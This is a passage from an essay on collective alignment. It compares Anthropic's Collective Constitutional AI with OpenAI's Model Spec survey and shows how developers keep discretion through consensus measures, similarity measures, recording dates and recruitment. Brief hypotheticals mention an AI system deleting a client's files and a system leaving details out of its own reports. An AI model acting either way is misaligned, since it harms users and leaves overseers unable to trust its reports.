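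The second is OpenAI's effort to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four responses to each of several prompts. A model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same responses by its reading of the document, and OpenAI looked for disagreements between the two sets of rankings.

| Choice | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
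|---|---|---|
| Participants | The team recruited 1,002 US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI | OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| First options | The team wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution | OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the four responses |
| New options | Participants wrote 1,127 statements, and the team's moderation left 275 | Participants wrote their own criteria for judging responses |
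| Aggregation | The team chose a consensus measure and a limit of 95 ideas | A reasoning model and a researcher each inferred possible changes |
| Wording | The team merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions | OpenAI's researchers revised the proposals during internal review |
| Final decision | The team trained the model on the resulting list | OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest |
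| Check | Standard tests, and paid raters from another platform | Model-based tests, with no direct check of the final proposals by participants |

Huang and colleagues had ordinary reasons for these choices. In pilots without seed statements, people were confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. The team removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model can't do that just by following a different constitution. They also published the data and code. They name merging, rewording and selection as sources of "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that could reasonably have gone another way.

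The choice of consensus measure, for example, can change how statements rank. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. Suppose 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second agree with statement X, while 75 per cent of each agree with statement Y. X scores 0.54 and Y scores 0.56, so Y ranks higher. But if the first group contains two thirds of the participants, X has more support overall, at 80 per cent to Y's 75. The measure protects smaller groups, which is a good reason to use it, but the participants didn't choose it.

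The limit of 95 ideas came from Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained that many. The team wanted to keep the two documents comparable and feared that training might fail with a very different constitution. So the length of the company's document determined how much of the public's list went into the new one.

In OpenAI's project, models did much of the work linking the reports to the result. They wrote the responses, and a reasoning model interpreted the Model Spec. In the automated version, a model also proposed amendments and kept those that brought the Model Spec Ranker closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. It warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker read the document, so the figure may partly measure how well the model predicts people rather than how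 well the document reflects their views.

OpenAI explains that its internal review considered risks that participants couldn't see in single examples, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. That is a sensible reason not to treat a survey as binding. It also means that the company kept the decision and used the public's answers as evidence.

A later project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released a set of contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from the participants, so readers can see why a crowd preferred one response as well as which one it preferred. Outsiders can use these data, and the data from the constitution project, to repeat the aggregation with other rules and see whether the result changes. They can't recover the views of people who never took part or reactions to responses that nobody generated.

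### How tools pass discretion on

Using all the earlier tools together may not solve these problems, because each tool limits one party's influence but needs an input that somebody has to choose.

A reward estimator that resists clones needs a measure of similarity. Suppose annotators compare three ways for the planner to respond to a request: acting at once, asking permission in one line, and asking permission at great length. Sixty per cent prefer acting at once to either question, and 85 per cent prefer the short question to the long one. A measure based on what the planner does treats the two questions as near copies and gives each a quarter of the weight. Acting at once then wins by 0.55 to 0.54. A measure based on length groups the two short responses and gives half the weight to the long question, and the short question wins by 0.65 to 0.58. The agenda setter can no longer win by adding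 copies, but whoever chooses the similarity measure gains some power over the result.

If preferences are recorded before people use the system, someone has to choose the date. In January the five stakeholders want 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9. In March, after news that another company's AI system has deleted a client's files, they want 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. By June they have calmed down and want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. None of them has used the planner, so it has influenced none of the three records. But the medians are 5, 8 and 6, so the designer can still change the target by choosing which record to use.

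A proof of correct execution needs an announced rule. In the example with statements X and Y, a developer with room for only one of them could announce overall support as its rule and prove that X won, or announce the consensus measure and prove that Y won. Both proofs would be valid, so the developer, as the rule's designer, would still be choosing between X and Y.

The tools reinforce each other if they are used in the right order. The designer can publish the similarity measure, the recording date and the rule before anyone reports a preference, and commit to not changing them later. The stakeholders could also draw the date by lot from a period agreed in advance, so that nobody can pick a convenient moment. But as with the artificial votes, a designer who can predict the reports can still choose favourable terms at the start.

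Some safeguards conflict. A record of people's preferences made before they encounter the system can't include their reactions to answers the system writes later. Resampling the menu from the current policy, which rescued A in the two-round example, depends on those reactions. The developer could ask people again, but by then the system may have influenced them. Or the developer could train a model to predict their reactions from the old record, as the Habermas Machine does from written opinions, but that would give the discretion to whoever trains the predictor.

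### Which roles to separate first

Separating every role would be slow and expensive, and an outside body may have aims of its own. It makes sense to start with the roles where a later check is least likely to reveal what happened. Counting the votes is a low priority, because a developer can safely do it if it has to publish the rule first and prove the result is correct.

The menu and the fallback for endorsement votes deserve the most attention. Nobody can tell from the reports that an option is missing, and neither honest voters nor a perfect proof can make up for its absence. The developer could still generate most of the options, since it can do so easily, as long as people outside the company can add some and someone other than the developer decides what happens after a rejection.

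The next priority is to have someone other than the system supply the evidence that people use to judge it, because no one can tell from the ballots what the system left out of its own reports. Independent records of its plans would help even if the developer kept every other role.

Recruitment is a harder case, because publishing the list of participants in advance, or comparing their ages and incomes with the population's, doesn't show whether a screening question has excluded people with unusual views. Collective Constitutional AI screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because their answers had caused problems in a pilot, and its published data can't show what those people would have wanted. A separate recruiter with no stake in the result could at least interview some of the people whom the screening excludes.
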